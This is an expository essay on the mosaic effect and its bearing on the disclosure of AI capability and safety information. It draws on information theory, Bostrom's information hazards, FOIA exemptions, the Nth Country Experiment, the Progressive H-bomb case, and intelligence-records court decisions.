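# The mosaic effect and the disclosure of AI capability and safety information

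## What the mosaic effect is, and what AI developers disclose

The mosaic effect means that pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive in combination. For example, someone who has a building's delivery schedule, staff list and photograph may be able to work out what goes on inside, even if each is unremarkable alone. The name comes from intelligence work, where analysts build up a picture from small tiles, and US agencies have relied on the idea for decades when refusing to release records. The same question now arises about the figures, test results and risk assessments that show what an advanced AI model can do and how well its developer controls it. A test score that looks harmless alone may not be harmless when combined with a research paper, a hardware order and a price list.

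The name is used for both a fact and an argument, which Jaffer (2010) distinguishes in *The Mosaic Theory*. He found it uncontroversial that insignificant information may become significant in combination, which is the mosaic effect. The controversy starts when someone uses this fact to justify, say, withholding a record that the public would otherwise receive or silencing a citizen who would otherwise have a right to speak. The mosaic argument, which courts and lawyers usually call the mosaic theory, is the claim that a harmless-looking item should stay secret because of what it could reveal in combination. Besides the mosaic effect, this argument assumes that the other pieces exist, that someone who would misuse the whole can get them, and that the item adds enough to outweigh the good its release would do.

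In US policy, the mosaic argument appears most often in decisions to classify documents and in refusals under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), according to an article at Just Security, a website on national-security law. Officials can classify a compilation of items that are each unclassified. FOIA gives the public a right to federal agency records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Agencies have used the argument more since September 11, 2001, a history the legal scholar David Pozen traced in a 2005 Yale Law Journal note. In the abstract, which appears in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he accepted the theory as "essentially valid" but complained that agencies applied it in unfalsifiable ways that invited abuse, and he wanted judges to examine such claims more closely than precedent required.

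The term also appears in a policy meant to promote publication. In 2013 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-13-13, *Open Data Policy*, which told federal agencies to release more of their data in forms that computers can read. In it, Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues defined the mosaic effect as what happens when a dataset poses no risk in isolation but could, with other available information, identify an individual or threaten another important interest such as security. Before releasing potentially sensitive data, agencies had to consider what was already public "in any medium and from any source". They also had to presume in favor of openness and document any decision not to publish a dataset. The memorandum exempted national security systems, so it is no guide to how intelligence agencies should behave, but it shows officials using the mosaic effect as a check before publishing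 each dataset.

Burwell and colleagues also noted that personal data that identifies nobody today can start to identify people as soon as someone else publishes another piece of information. The same problem arises well beyond privacy. An agency may correctly judge a release harmless one year and find that someone else's publication has made it harmful the next.

### A secret in two halves

The simplest exact example comes from information theory. Let A and B be independent yes-or-no facts, each written as 1 or 0 and as random as a fair coin toss. Let the secret S be a third yes-or-no fact, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. Engineers call this operation exclusive-or and write S = A XOR B.

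| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who knows neither A nor B gives S = 1 a probability of one half. If the reader learns that A is 0, two rows of the table remain possible, one with S = 0 and one with S = 1, so the probability is still one half. Learning only B doesn't change the probability either, but learning both A and B determines S. The usual measure of this is mutual information, written I(A : S), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Here I(A : S) = 0 and I(B : S) = 0, while I(A, B : S) = 1 bit.

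*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) treats this as the standard case of synergy, meaning information that the whole carries and no single part does. A single input to XOR, such as fragment A, still excludes possibilities, as *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) points out. It excludes half of them, split evenly between the two possible values of S, so the odds on S do not change.

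Redundant facts work the opposite way. If A and B are both copies of S, either one reveals the secret completely and the other adds nothing. An official who has already released A therefore does no further harm by releasing B.

The two cases differ in marginal contribution, which is how much one more disclosure adds to what a reader can already find out. If K is everything the reader already has and X is the next disclosure, the marginal contribution of X is I(K, X : S) − I(K : S). The table below gives the marginal contribution in bits for four arrangements that Griffith and Koch discuss.

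| How the secret depends on A and B | A, released alone | B, once A is out | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| S is 1 when A and B differ (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are both copies of S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S is a pair of facts, A being one and B the other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| S is 1 only when A and B are both 1 (AND) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The AND row is probably closest to a real mosaic, in which each fragment is likely to reveal a little by itself. Each fact in that row shifts the odds somewhat on its own, and the pair carries about 0.19 bits more information than the sum of what each carries alone.

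In the XOR row, A and B are interchangeable, but whichever is released last reveals the entire bit. How much an item reveals therefore depends on what else has been released and what else the reader can guess. Suppose B is still secret, but a well-informed reader knows that it is 0 nine times in ten. That reader learns about 0.53 bits from A alone, while a reader who knows nothing about B learns nothing. An intelligence service is presumably well informed in this way. The sound part of the mosaic argument is that an expert could use an item in which an outsider, or a judge, may see nothing.

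Two of Griffith and Koch's variations on XOR add a third fact. In one, the third fact is a copy of A. The copy adds nothing for a reader who already has A and B, but a reader can now learn the secret, S, by combining B with either A or the copy. An agency that withholds A while the copy circulates therefore protects nothing. In the other variation, the third fact reveals S by itself, so combining A and B adds nothing to what the reader already knows.

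The mere possibility that a record could be combined with another fact to reveal a secret does not distinguish a dangerous record from a harmless one. Take any secret S and any unrelated coin toss A, and define B as A XOR S. A and B together reveal S, although neither does alone. The same construction works for every random bit and every secret. A refusal to disclose therefore needs evidence about whether a fact like B exists and who could get hold of it. This supports Pozen's complaint about unfalsifiable claims, because an agency that never has to identify B can make the mosaic argument about any record it holds.

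Outside a toy example, nobody knows the probabilities, so nobody can compute the marginal contributions of an AI company's documents in bits. It is still useful to ask how much each proposed disclosure would add to what readers can already learn about S. Bits measure only how much a reader learns about S, not how bad it would be for that reader to know it.

### Hazardous knowledge and commercially sensitive knowledge

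Disclosures about AI can do two kinds of harm. They can reveal hazardous knowledge, which helps someone injure other people, for instance by showing how to make a pathogen more lethal or break into a power grid. They can also reveal commercially sensitive knowledge, which helps a rival company. The rival might learn which training method worked or how cheaply a developer can run its model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard", which covers both dangerous knowledge and trade secrets. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is an "enemy hazard", the danger that an enemy grows stronger by learning something. Another is a "competitiveness hazard", the danger that a competitor does, which includes a firm's loss of intellectual property. These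 harms arise in much the same way but affect different people. The spread of hazardous knowledge may harm anyone, while the spread of a trade secret harms the developer and may well benefit its customers through competition. If a developer withholds information and describes it only as "sensitive", readers can't tell which kind of harm is at stake, and the two do not justify the same amount of secrecy.

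Bostrom also distinguished a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is enough to create a risk. He noted that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to replicate it. An announcement that an AI model has found a new way to attack a widely used program may be an idea hazard even though it contains no instructions.

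Repeating public information usually adds little risk, but it can add some by creating what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search through, and drawing attention to a potent one can shorten the search, even if every relevant fact is already in print. Concealment can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom did not offer his catalog of information hazards as a case for secrecy. He thought that the best response to such a hazard is in many cases to do nothing, and he observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

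### What AI developers publish or hand over

The information at issue in AI comes in a handful of forms, which overlap a good deal.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Why outsiders want it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations) | It is a rough guide to a model's cost and power, and some laws use it to decide which models they cover |
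| Benchmark scores | Results on standard sets of test questions or tasks | They let buyers and researchers compare models and follow the pace of progress |
| Evaluation summaries | Short accounts of particular tests, among them dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons | They give early warning of a dangerous ability and some evidence on whether safeguards hold |
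| System cards | The document a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards | It is often the fullest single account of a model that the public gets |
| Risk reports | The developer's own assessment of how much danger its models pose and whether its precautions are adequate | Critics and regulators can check the reasoning behind a decision to release a model |
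| Research papers | Methods and findings in enough detail for other specialists to follow | Researchers can test the results and build on them, including results on safety |

Some rows could contribute to both harms. A training-compute figure is mainly of commercial interest, but an evaluation summary might help a would-be attacker if it included the prompts that got past a safeguard, and a rival if it showed where the model was weak. A system card can contain both kinds of information, along with a great deal that is useful to neither an attacker nor a rival.

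Developers can use tiered access, giving the public a summary of a document and giving regulators or vetted evaluators the fuller record. In the United States, a document that a company gives to a federal agency can become an agency record, which anyone may then request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

### The parts of FOIA that matter here

Congress enacted FOIA in 1966. As Barczewski (2024), in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, explains, agencies must publish certain materials without waiting for a request, and must release other covered records to people who ask. The nine exemptions permit agencies to withhold information but do not require it, a point that the Congressional Research Service (2020) stresses. Five of them bear on AI records or on the older disputes over the mosaic argument:

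- Exemption 1 covers properly classified national-security information.
- Exemption 3 covers matters that another statute exempts; the wording in the *Statutory Appendix* to a Supreme Court filing requires that statute either to leave the agency no discretion or to set particular criteria for withholding.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also confidential or privileged commercial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. Since a Supreme Court decision of 2019, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, information can count as confidential without any showing that release would cause competitive harm, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*.
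- Exemption 5 covers memorandums and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, such as privileged legal advice.
- Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records, but only where release would bring about one of several listed harms, such as interference with enforcement proceedings.

Hazardous knowledge will tend to fall under Exemption 1, if the government has classified it, and commercially sensitive knowledge under Exemption 4.

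A requester who sues will find it hard to argue about a document they have never seen. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973. According to LLRX, a legal research site, the court required the agency to list each withholding with a specific exemption and a justification. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* explains that it lets a judge decide rationally, without reading the material, whether the agency must release it.

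The other safeguard is segregability, an agency's duty to release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The statute's phrase is "any reasonably segregable portion", and the Department of Justice reminds agencies in its guidance that they must consider individual portions of a record even when some of it is exempt.

Both safeguards assume that someone can judge a record piece by piece. The mosaic argument is that a piece may look harmless only because the person judging it lacks the others, which casts doubt on that assumption. Even the index could then provide pieces of the mosaic. Taken far enough, the argument leads to blanket withholding, where an agency refuses to release a whole category of information without judging its items separately. But an agency can instead apply the argument to a single paragraph or figure, explain what a reader could combine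 it with, and release the rest of the page.

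## Nuclear weapon design assembled from open sources

A mosaic is dangerous only if someone can assemble it. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out whether anyone could. It asked a few young physicists who knew nothing about weapon design to work out a bomb design from published material. In 1979 a freelance writer pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb for a magazine, and the government sued to block publication.

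### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1960, France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon. Analysts then began to speak of the "Nth country problem", since nobody knew how many more would follow, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for the next country to design a weapon without secret help.

The Nth Country Experiment began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) gives the three men's specialties as beta decay, solid-state physics and liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. They had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a few such weapons would give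 a small nation more influence in its foreign relations.

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprinted the experiment's rules. The physicists could use any unclassified information they could find. They could also ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments based on open techniques, but they had to define each problem themselves in writing, and the staff were not to volunteer anything. The laboratory kept them away from its weapon designers because a colleague might give something away with "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". All three still needed security clearances because, under the Atomic Energy Act, anything they worked out about bomb design was secret from the moment they thought of it, even though every source was public.

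Much of the work was ordinary library research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes an interview in which Selden remembered looking up one subject after another and stumbling across articles and books. This research soon gave the group the basic concepts, which a private planning association had already published in 1960. Getting from there to a final design took far longer, and they kept underestimating how long it would take. They recalled that "a major part of the problem was to come up with the right questions". In all, they spent about three person-years over two and a half years, nearly half of it on writing up.

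They knew that a bomb could be built, which gave them one large advantage over the scientists who built the first ones. Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, who testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off". Bostrom would call this knowledge an idea hazard, and no later secrecy could undo its disclosure.

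Whether the design would have worked is still in dispute. In April 1967 the laboratory put it through a hypothetical test, but the Department of Energy removed the results before releasing the reports. In *No Experience Necessary*, Stober (2003) presented the experiment as proof that three newcomers could design a working atom bomb. Dobson recalled that James Frank, who edited the summary report, told them the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

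Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that the bomb would reach its expected yield. He cited the surviving fragments of a critique by two Livermore physicists, who ran the design through computer codes that the designers lacked, got different numbers, and concluded that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, guessed at a few kilotons at most and found no sign in the summary report that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. The later briefing record weakens this last point, because in it Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that they could treat this as an unclassified fact. However, he did not define success in the passages that the censors left in. The evidence supports the claim that the laboratory thought the design credible, but it does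 not support any particular yield.

The experiment also left out most of what makes a bomb hard to build. Under its rules, the physicists had to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and the laboratory set aside the problem of producing the nuclear material. According to an appendix, the plants to produce it would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. Burr considers access to this material the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Biology has a similar gap between having information and being able to act on it.

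The part that the laboratory did test also required skilled physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested that they would not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that the understanding behind them was much harder to pass on.

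The Department of Energy also withheld the bibliography. Every item on it was public, but the physicists had spent years learning which publications were useful, and their list would save a successor much of that time. The mosaic argument is strongest here because the agency knows what the list would add and can withhold it without withholding everything else. Its reviewers may still have withheld too much. The National Security Archive appealed against cuts to the briefing record, arguing that the department had probably already released some of the same information in the summary report.

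### United States v. The Progressive

Howard Morland wrote about energy and nuclear weapons for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. In *The H-Bomb Secret*, Morland (1979) said that he learned how a hydrogen bomb works "simply by reading and asking questions", with no security clearance or classified documents. He acknowledged that some pieces might be missing, but said that people in a position to know had confirmed the general accuracy of his account. In *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in the Washington Post that he had interviewed government scientists with the Energy Department's permission. Morland thought that citizens needed such facts to form opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor, Erwin Knoll, hoped to show that the country's safety did not depend on secrecy.

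On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the draft to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data, a legal category covering all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. The government can apply the category even to ideas that private citizens develop without its involvement, and last did so in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021). The officials did not object to the rest of the article and offered to help rewrite the secret portions. Knoll told them he was "incredulous" that a writer of Morland's limited background could so easily penetrate such an important secret, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The magazine declined the offer, and the government sued.

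In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the government made a mosaic argument (Warren, 1979). It claimed a right to censor even information that began in the public domain if, "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the United States. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the same material and that other countries either had it or could get it.

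On March 26 Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction barring publication of the disputed portions until the case was decided. He believed it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history. His findings rest on a mosaic argument and on a separate ground, that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose own published article the defense had used as a source, swore that the design Morland described did not appear in the public literature. If Bethe was right, part of the article was an ordinary secret, and the case for blocking that part did not depend on the mosaic argument.

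The mosaic ground concerned the parts that were public. Warren thought it took expertise to recognize which facts mattered, ask the right questions and guess well where the sources ran out. He cited G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which hardly any other reader could have done. The Livermore physicists had also found that choosing the right questions was much of the work. Readers of a finished article get the results of that work even if they could not have done it themselves.

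Warren thought the article might let a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. He also observed that only five countries had the bomb some twenty-six years after the first American explosion. This counts against the claim that the information was easy to obtain, but not decisively, because the need for heavy industry would explain the small number just as well.

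This mosaic argument is more careful than most because the government identified the article, the passages and the kind of reader who would benefit, and asked to suppress only part of the text. The weaker step is what Warren called the disparity of risk. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would infringe the freedom of the press, whereas a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". By that reasoning, the government would win almost any nuclear case, however little the publication added. The strength of the ruling therefore depends on the evidence about what was already available, which soon became less favorable to the government.

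By June the defense had learned that two classified reports on hydrogen weapons had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, for several years because someone had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed what the government called the essential secret. Warren kept the injunction in place. He ruled that a mistaken release did not legally put information into the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read the reports. That may be sound law, but it does not settle how much Morland's article would help a foreign weapons program, since a program that had sent someone to the library would have gained very little from the article.

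The case never reached a final ruling. On Sunday, September 16, the Madison Press Connection, a local newspaper, printed an eighteen-page letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, that set out the key principles. The next day, the government gave up its effort to stop the magazine. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed on October 1, and Morland's article appeared in November. The editors of The Progressive believed the government withdrew because it would have lost. Warren's opinion is weak support today for the claim that a collection of public facts can be a secret, since no higher court ruled on it.

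Some officials doubted that Morland had worked from public sources alone. The government told the appeals court that the evidence pointed to "significant guidance" from someone with access to secrets. But some evidence supported Morland. During the lawsuit, Milwaukee Sentinel reporter Joe Manning wrote his own articles on the bomb, using material he said he had found in libraries. Sources told Babcock and O'Toole that Manning repeated some of Morland's mistakes, and Manning's editor said this was because both men had read the same public material. If Morland did have inside help, his article is a weaker example of the mosaic effect and shows more about how useful a little confirmation can be.

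### Confirmation by censorship

The government's best point in 1979 was that public sources did not confirm which of their conflicting accounts was true. It dismissed most of the published articles that the defense produced as a "literature of speculation", and Warren agreed that naming the essential ideas is different from mentioning many ideas that may or may not matter. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs but nowhere correctly described the one that the United States used. He relied on an earlier appeals court decision, *Knopf v. Colby*, which had distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by an official in a position to know.

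The Livermore physicists saw their own position the same way. They kept a record of possible leaks inside the laboratory, including several casual remarks by colleagues. They explained that these remarks mattered because the colleagues knew weapon design, and that they would have thought nothing of the same remarks from someone who didn't.

But if official confirmation is so informative, an official objection can be too. Suppose that a reader has found eight accounts of a weapon, all equally plausible, and that exactly one is correct. Suppose also that the government always objects to a correct account and, out of caution, objects to a wrong one a tenth of the time. Before any objection, each account has a 12.5 percent chance of being right. Once the government objects to one of them, the chance that this account is right becomes

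(1/8 × 1) / (1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/10) ≈ 0.59.

The objection alone has raised the figure to 59 percent, without anyone publishing a technical fact. This confirmation by censorship would not happen if officials objected to every account, right or wrong, because an objection would then reveal nothing and the figure would stay at 12.5 percent. That is an argument for blanket withholding, and probably a better one than the usual appeal to unknown fragments. Blanket withholding works for an agency's own files, where officials can give everyone the same refusal. It could not work for a whole literature in private hands, because the government would have had to sue over wrong guesses as well as right ones.

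In the *Progressive* case, by contrast, the government had to persuade a judge that Morland's account, unlike the others, was right. Warren then ruled publicly that it was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in print. His June opinion, as now published, lists the ideas that mattered and identifies the one he thought was not yet public. The magazine had asked the Energy Department to check the article, and the government more or less did so by suing. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress it.

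The court papers may have leaked more directly. The government admitted that some of its secret filings were more sensitive than the article, and Energy Department officials thought parts of Hansen's letter resembled the wording of the government's briefs. The magazine's lawyers denied any breach and said Morland and his editors had never had access to those filings. No leak had been proven when the government dropped the case, but by then the litigation had produced new sensitive documents that a few outside experts were allowed to read.

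In a similar dispute in 2015, the Energy Department asked the physicist Kenneth Ford for extensive cuts to his history of the hydrogen bomb but did not try to block its publication, according to FAS's *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). The New York Times reported the disagreement, and the book reached number one in Amazon's nuclear physics category.

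## Intelligence records and the September 11 detainees: courts that accepted the argument

The government had to sue to keep Morland's article out of print, but when an agency holds the records itself, it can refuse to release them, and whoever wants them has to sue. Judges in these lawsuits have sometimes accepted the mosaic argument on less evidence than Warren had. In *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the Justice Department keep secret the names of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. Judge David Sentelle conceded that a single name might appear trivial but thought that it "could be of great use to al Qaeda". In support, he quoted a sentence about what "may seem trivial to the uninformed", which the Supreme Court had used in 1985 and which goes back to a 1972 case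 about a former CIA employee who wanted to write about the agency.

### From a secrecy agreement to the Supreme Court

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. When he joined, he signed an agreement not to disclose classified information without permission. After resigning, he published a novel about a "National Intelligence Agency" and a magazine article criticizing the CIA, and he sent a publisher the outline of a book about his experiences. In 1972 a court ordered him to submit any writing about intelligence to the CIA before publishing it. The case did not involve FOIA, since nobody had requested a record.

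Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972), in *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti*, upheld the agreement but limited the order to classified information that was not already public. Marchetti could challenge the CIA's objections in court, but a judge would decide only whether the information was classified and whether an earlier disclosure had made it public, not whether officials had been right to classify it. Haynsworth reasoned that the significance of one item often depends on many others, so something that looks trivial may matter greatly to a person with "a broad view of the scene", and judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to have that view. He gave no example of such an item and didn't need one, because the court was ruling on the agreement and not on any particular passage.

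Judge Craven agreed with the result but not with a flat rule against reviewing classification. He would have presumed that officials had classified the information reasonably, and let a challenger prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. The history of Marchetti's book suggests that Craven had a point. The government first demanded 339 deletions, then reduced them to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers, according to the Middle Tennessee State University encyclopedia entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. Some of the 171 deletions it dropped may have been bargaining concessions, but the CIA is unlikely to have given up half its list if every item had been dangerous to someone with a broad view of the scene.

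Congress soon rejected the flat rule for FOIA cases. The Supreme Court had held in 1973 that judges could not review whether a document deserved its classification, and in 1974 Congress amended the law to make them decide whether records "are in fact properly classified". The law professor Stephen Schulhofer recounts in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that President Ford wanted judges to uphold any classification that had a reasonable basis. Congress overrode his veto and required judges to decide the matter afresh. However, the committee that settled the final text expected them to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn affidavit. Judges reviewing a classification could therefore still cite Haynsworth's reason for taking the agency's word.

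The word "mosaic" itself appears in *Halkin v. Helms*, another case outside FOIA. The plaintiffs were 27 individuals and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War (Robb, 1978). They accused the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, of collecting their international calls and cables without a warrant, and they needed the agency to confirm or deny it. The government replied that any answer would reveal what the NSA could collect. It invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets a high official keep information out of a lawsuit by certifying that it is too sensitive to disclose. The trial judge accepted this for one surveillance program, Minaret, but not for another, Shamrock, because much about Shamrock was already public. The appeals court upheld the privilege for both. Nothing public had identified Shamrock's targets, and the court thought modern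 intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger operations.

The government had a sound reason to refuse an answer to everyone. If the NSA told each person it had not intercepted that they were in the clear, its silence toward anyone else would identify them as a target. A foreign service that knew who the targets were, and how they had communicated, might then work out which channels the NSA was watching. A uniform refusal avoids this, as uniform objections would have done with the accounts of the hydrogen bomb. FOIA has a counterpart, the Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. (The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship allegedly built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine.)

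But the refusal to answer in *Halkin* meant the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had spied on them, so no judge would decide whether the spying was legal. In *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, three judges of the same court, including Bazelon, wanted the full court to rehear the case.

*Halkin* should be a poor guide to FOIA cases. As Schulhofer explains, the state secrets privilege can end an entire lawsuit on grounds that the plaintiff never sees. But an agency that invokes Exemption 1 has to identify the classified material page by page, release whatever can be separated from it, and carry the burden of proof. Courts nevertheless soon began to say that agency affidavits deserved "utmost deference" in FOIA cases too.

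The first of the major FOIA cases began in 1976, when Morton Halperin asked the CIA for its fee agreements with outside lawyers, and their bills, since June 1972. The CIA released the records on unclassified work and its standard contract for classified work. It withheld the names of lawyers who had worked on covert activities and the amounts it had paid them, relying on Exemption 3 and a statute that required its director to protect "intelligence sources and methods".

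The CIA gave a fairly concrete reason for withholding the names. A hostile intelligence service that learned a lawyer's name could investigate his contacts and movements to work out what else he did for the CIA. Such lawyers set up companies, bought property and arranged new legal names for defectors. A CIA official also testified that at least two lawyers had asked to end their secret work for the agency because of continuing disclosures. In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Wilkey (1980) found all this "very convincing".

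The CIA argued that an analyst could infer the size and nature of an operation from a large legal bill. Wilkey acknowledged that this case for withholding the fees was weaker than the one for withholding the names, and he used the mosaic argument to make up the difference. He wrote that a piece of intelligence information is "much like a piece of jigsaw puzzle" and that the amount of a fee could prove useful alongside "other small leads". He did not say what the other leads were. How much the fee added would depend almost entirely on them, since a reader can learn very little from a sum of money with no lawyer or transaction attached to it.

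Wilkey also wrote that a court should accept an agency's statement if it is plausible and reasonably detailed, unless other evidence contradicts it or the agency has acted in bad faith. He refused to require proof that similar disclosures had done harm before, because a competent hostile service would leave no trace and because the exemption is meant to prevent harm. Those are fair reasons not to demand proof of past harm, but the standard leaves the requester, who has not seen the record, badly placed to contradict the agency.

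Wilkey accepted that the bill could lead someone to the operation, so Schulhofer overstates the case when he says the court in *Halperin* admitted that it could see no way for the fees to endanger national security. Wilkey also found the fees exempt under another statute, which covers the salaries of CIA personnel, because he counted the lawyers' fees as salaries. The CIA would therefore have won on the fees without the jigsaw argument, which is the ground the Supreme Court took up five years later.

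In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the requesters wanted the names and institutions of researchers in a government-sponsored behavior modification program. The CIA relied on the same statute as in *Halperin* and argued that naming an institution would lead people to its researchers, who were confidential sources. The Supreme Court agreed. As Sentelle later recounted, the Court combined Wilkey's jigsaw comparison with Haynsworth's sentence about the uninformed, and said that the director's decisions deserved "great deference" because he, unlike judges, knew "the whole picture".

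This inference was short, and a judge could have checked it without the whole picture. A reader who knows the university and the subject can probably find the professor. The requesters' best reply was that the CIA had already named many of the institutions. The Court answered that a government may release some information to "send a message" to allies or enemies. A simpler answer is that each institution's name leads to that institution's own researchers, so naming one university does little to expose the people at another, and disclosing the next name would still reveal about as much as before.

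*Sims* made courts more deferential well beyond cases with such short inferences. Schulhofer finds that judges had already become more deferential soon after 1974 and that this deference became more entrenched after 1985. In his view, most courts now apply in practice the reasonable-basis test that Congress refused to enact.

### The September 11 detainees

On October 29, 2001, the Center for National Security Studies and other groups asked the Justice Department for the names of everyone it had detained in its investigation of the attacks, along with their lawyers' names, the charges, and the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. The groups cited press reports that the government was jailing people without probable cause and interfering with their right to a lawyer. The last official tally, in early November 2001, was 1,182 detainees. The government held more than 700 people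 on immigration charges and 134 on federal criminal charges. It would not say how many it held as material witnesses, people whose testimony a grand jury might need. It released the names of those facing criminal charges but withheld most of the rest.

The department relied mainly on Exemption 7(A), which covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". It asked the courts to consider the effect of releasing all the names together. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2002 that this kind of argument belonged only under Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and that Exemption 7(A) required an individual assessment. She ordered the department to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers, unless a detainee objected, but let it withhold the dates and places. The appeals court reversed her decision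 on the names by two votes to one.

In the majority opinion, Sentelle reasoned that al Qaeda would generally know where its members had been around September 11 and what they had been doing. By comparing that knowledge with a complete list of detainees, it could see which members the investigators had found, which they had missed, and where they were concentrating their efforts. Only a complete list would let the group conclude that a member who was not on it had escaped notice. Sentelle thus identified who would use the list and what they would combine it with, which the CIA never did for its legal fees.

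The requesters replied that terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody. Sentelle said the court could not assess that, and that official confirmation would be valuable even to a group that already had good suspicions. He gave the example of a member whom the government had detained briefly, released and kept under surveillance without the group's knowledge. The government also predicted that terrorists would intimidate detainees whose names became public and that future witnesses would be slower to come forward. These are reasons to protect a particular person's name even if nobody could combine it with other information.

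Much of the opinion concerns whether judges or officials should assess the danger of disclosure. Courts had already deferred to officials under Exemptions 1 and 3, and Sentelle saw no reason to treat 7(A) differently, because the danger to national security mattered more than which exemption applied. He wrote that judges were in "an extremely poor position to second-guess" counterterrorism officials.

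Judge Tatel, in dissent, agreed that the government could keep some of the information secret but objected that it had not separated that information from the rest. The only sworn declaration written for this case came from James Reynolds, head of the Justice Department's terrorism section. Reynolds acknowledged that some detainees had turned out to be innocent and to know nothing useful, and Tatel could not see how the names of people unknown to any terrorist group would help such a group follow the investigation. The majority suggested that these people might have attended the same mosques or belonged to the same community groups as the hijackers. Tatel answered that if this was true of some detainees, Reynolds should say so under oath. He added that Reynolds had written only that disclosure "may reveal" the focus of the investigation, whereas the statute requires harm that one could reasonably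 expect.

The two opinions also differed on each kind of information.

| Information | How the majority thought terrorists could use it | Tatel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Detainees' names | To see whom the investigators had found and whom they had missed | The list would leave out people whom the government had only questioned. If it detained two people in Detroit but questioned a thousand in Chicago, the list would point to the wrong city |
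| Lawyers' names | Reporters would contact the lawyers and compile the list of detainees themselves | Professional rules generally forbid lawyers to identify a client without the client's consent |
| Dates and places of arrest | To follow the investigation step by step | Places might well be revealing, but Reynolds had not explained whether dates alone would be |
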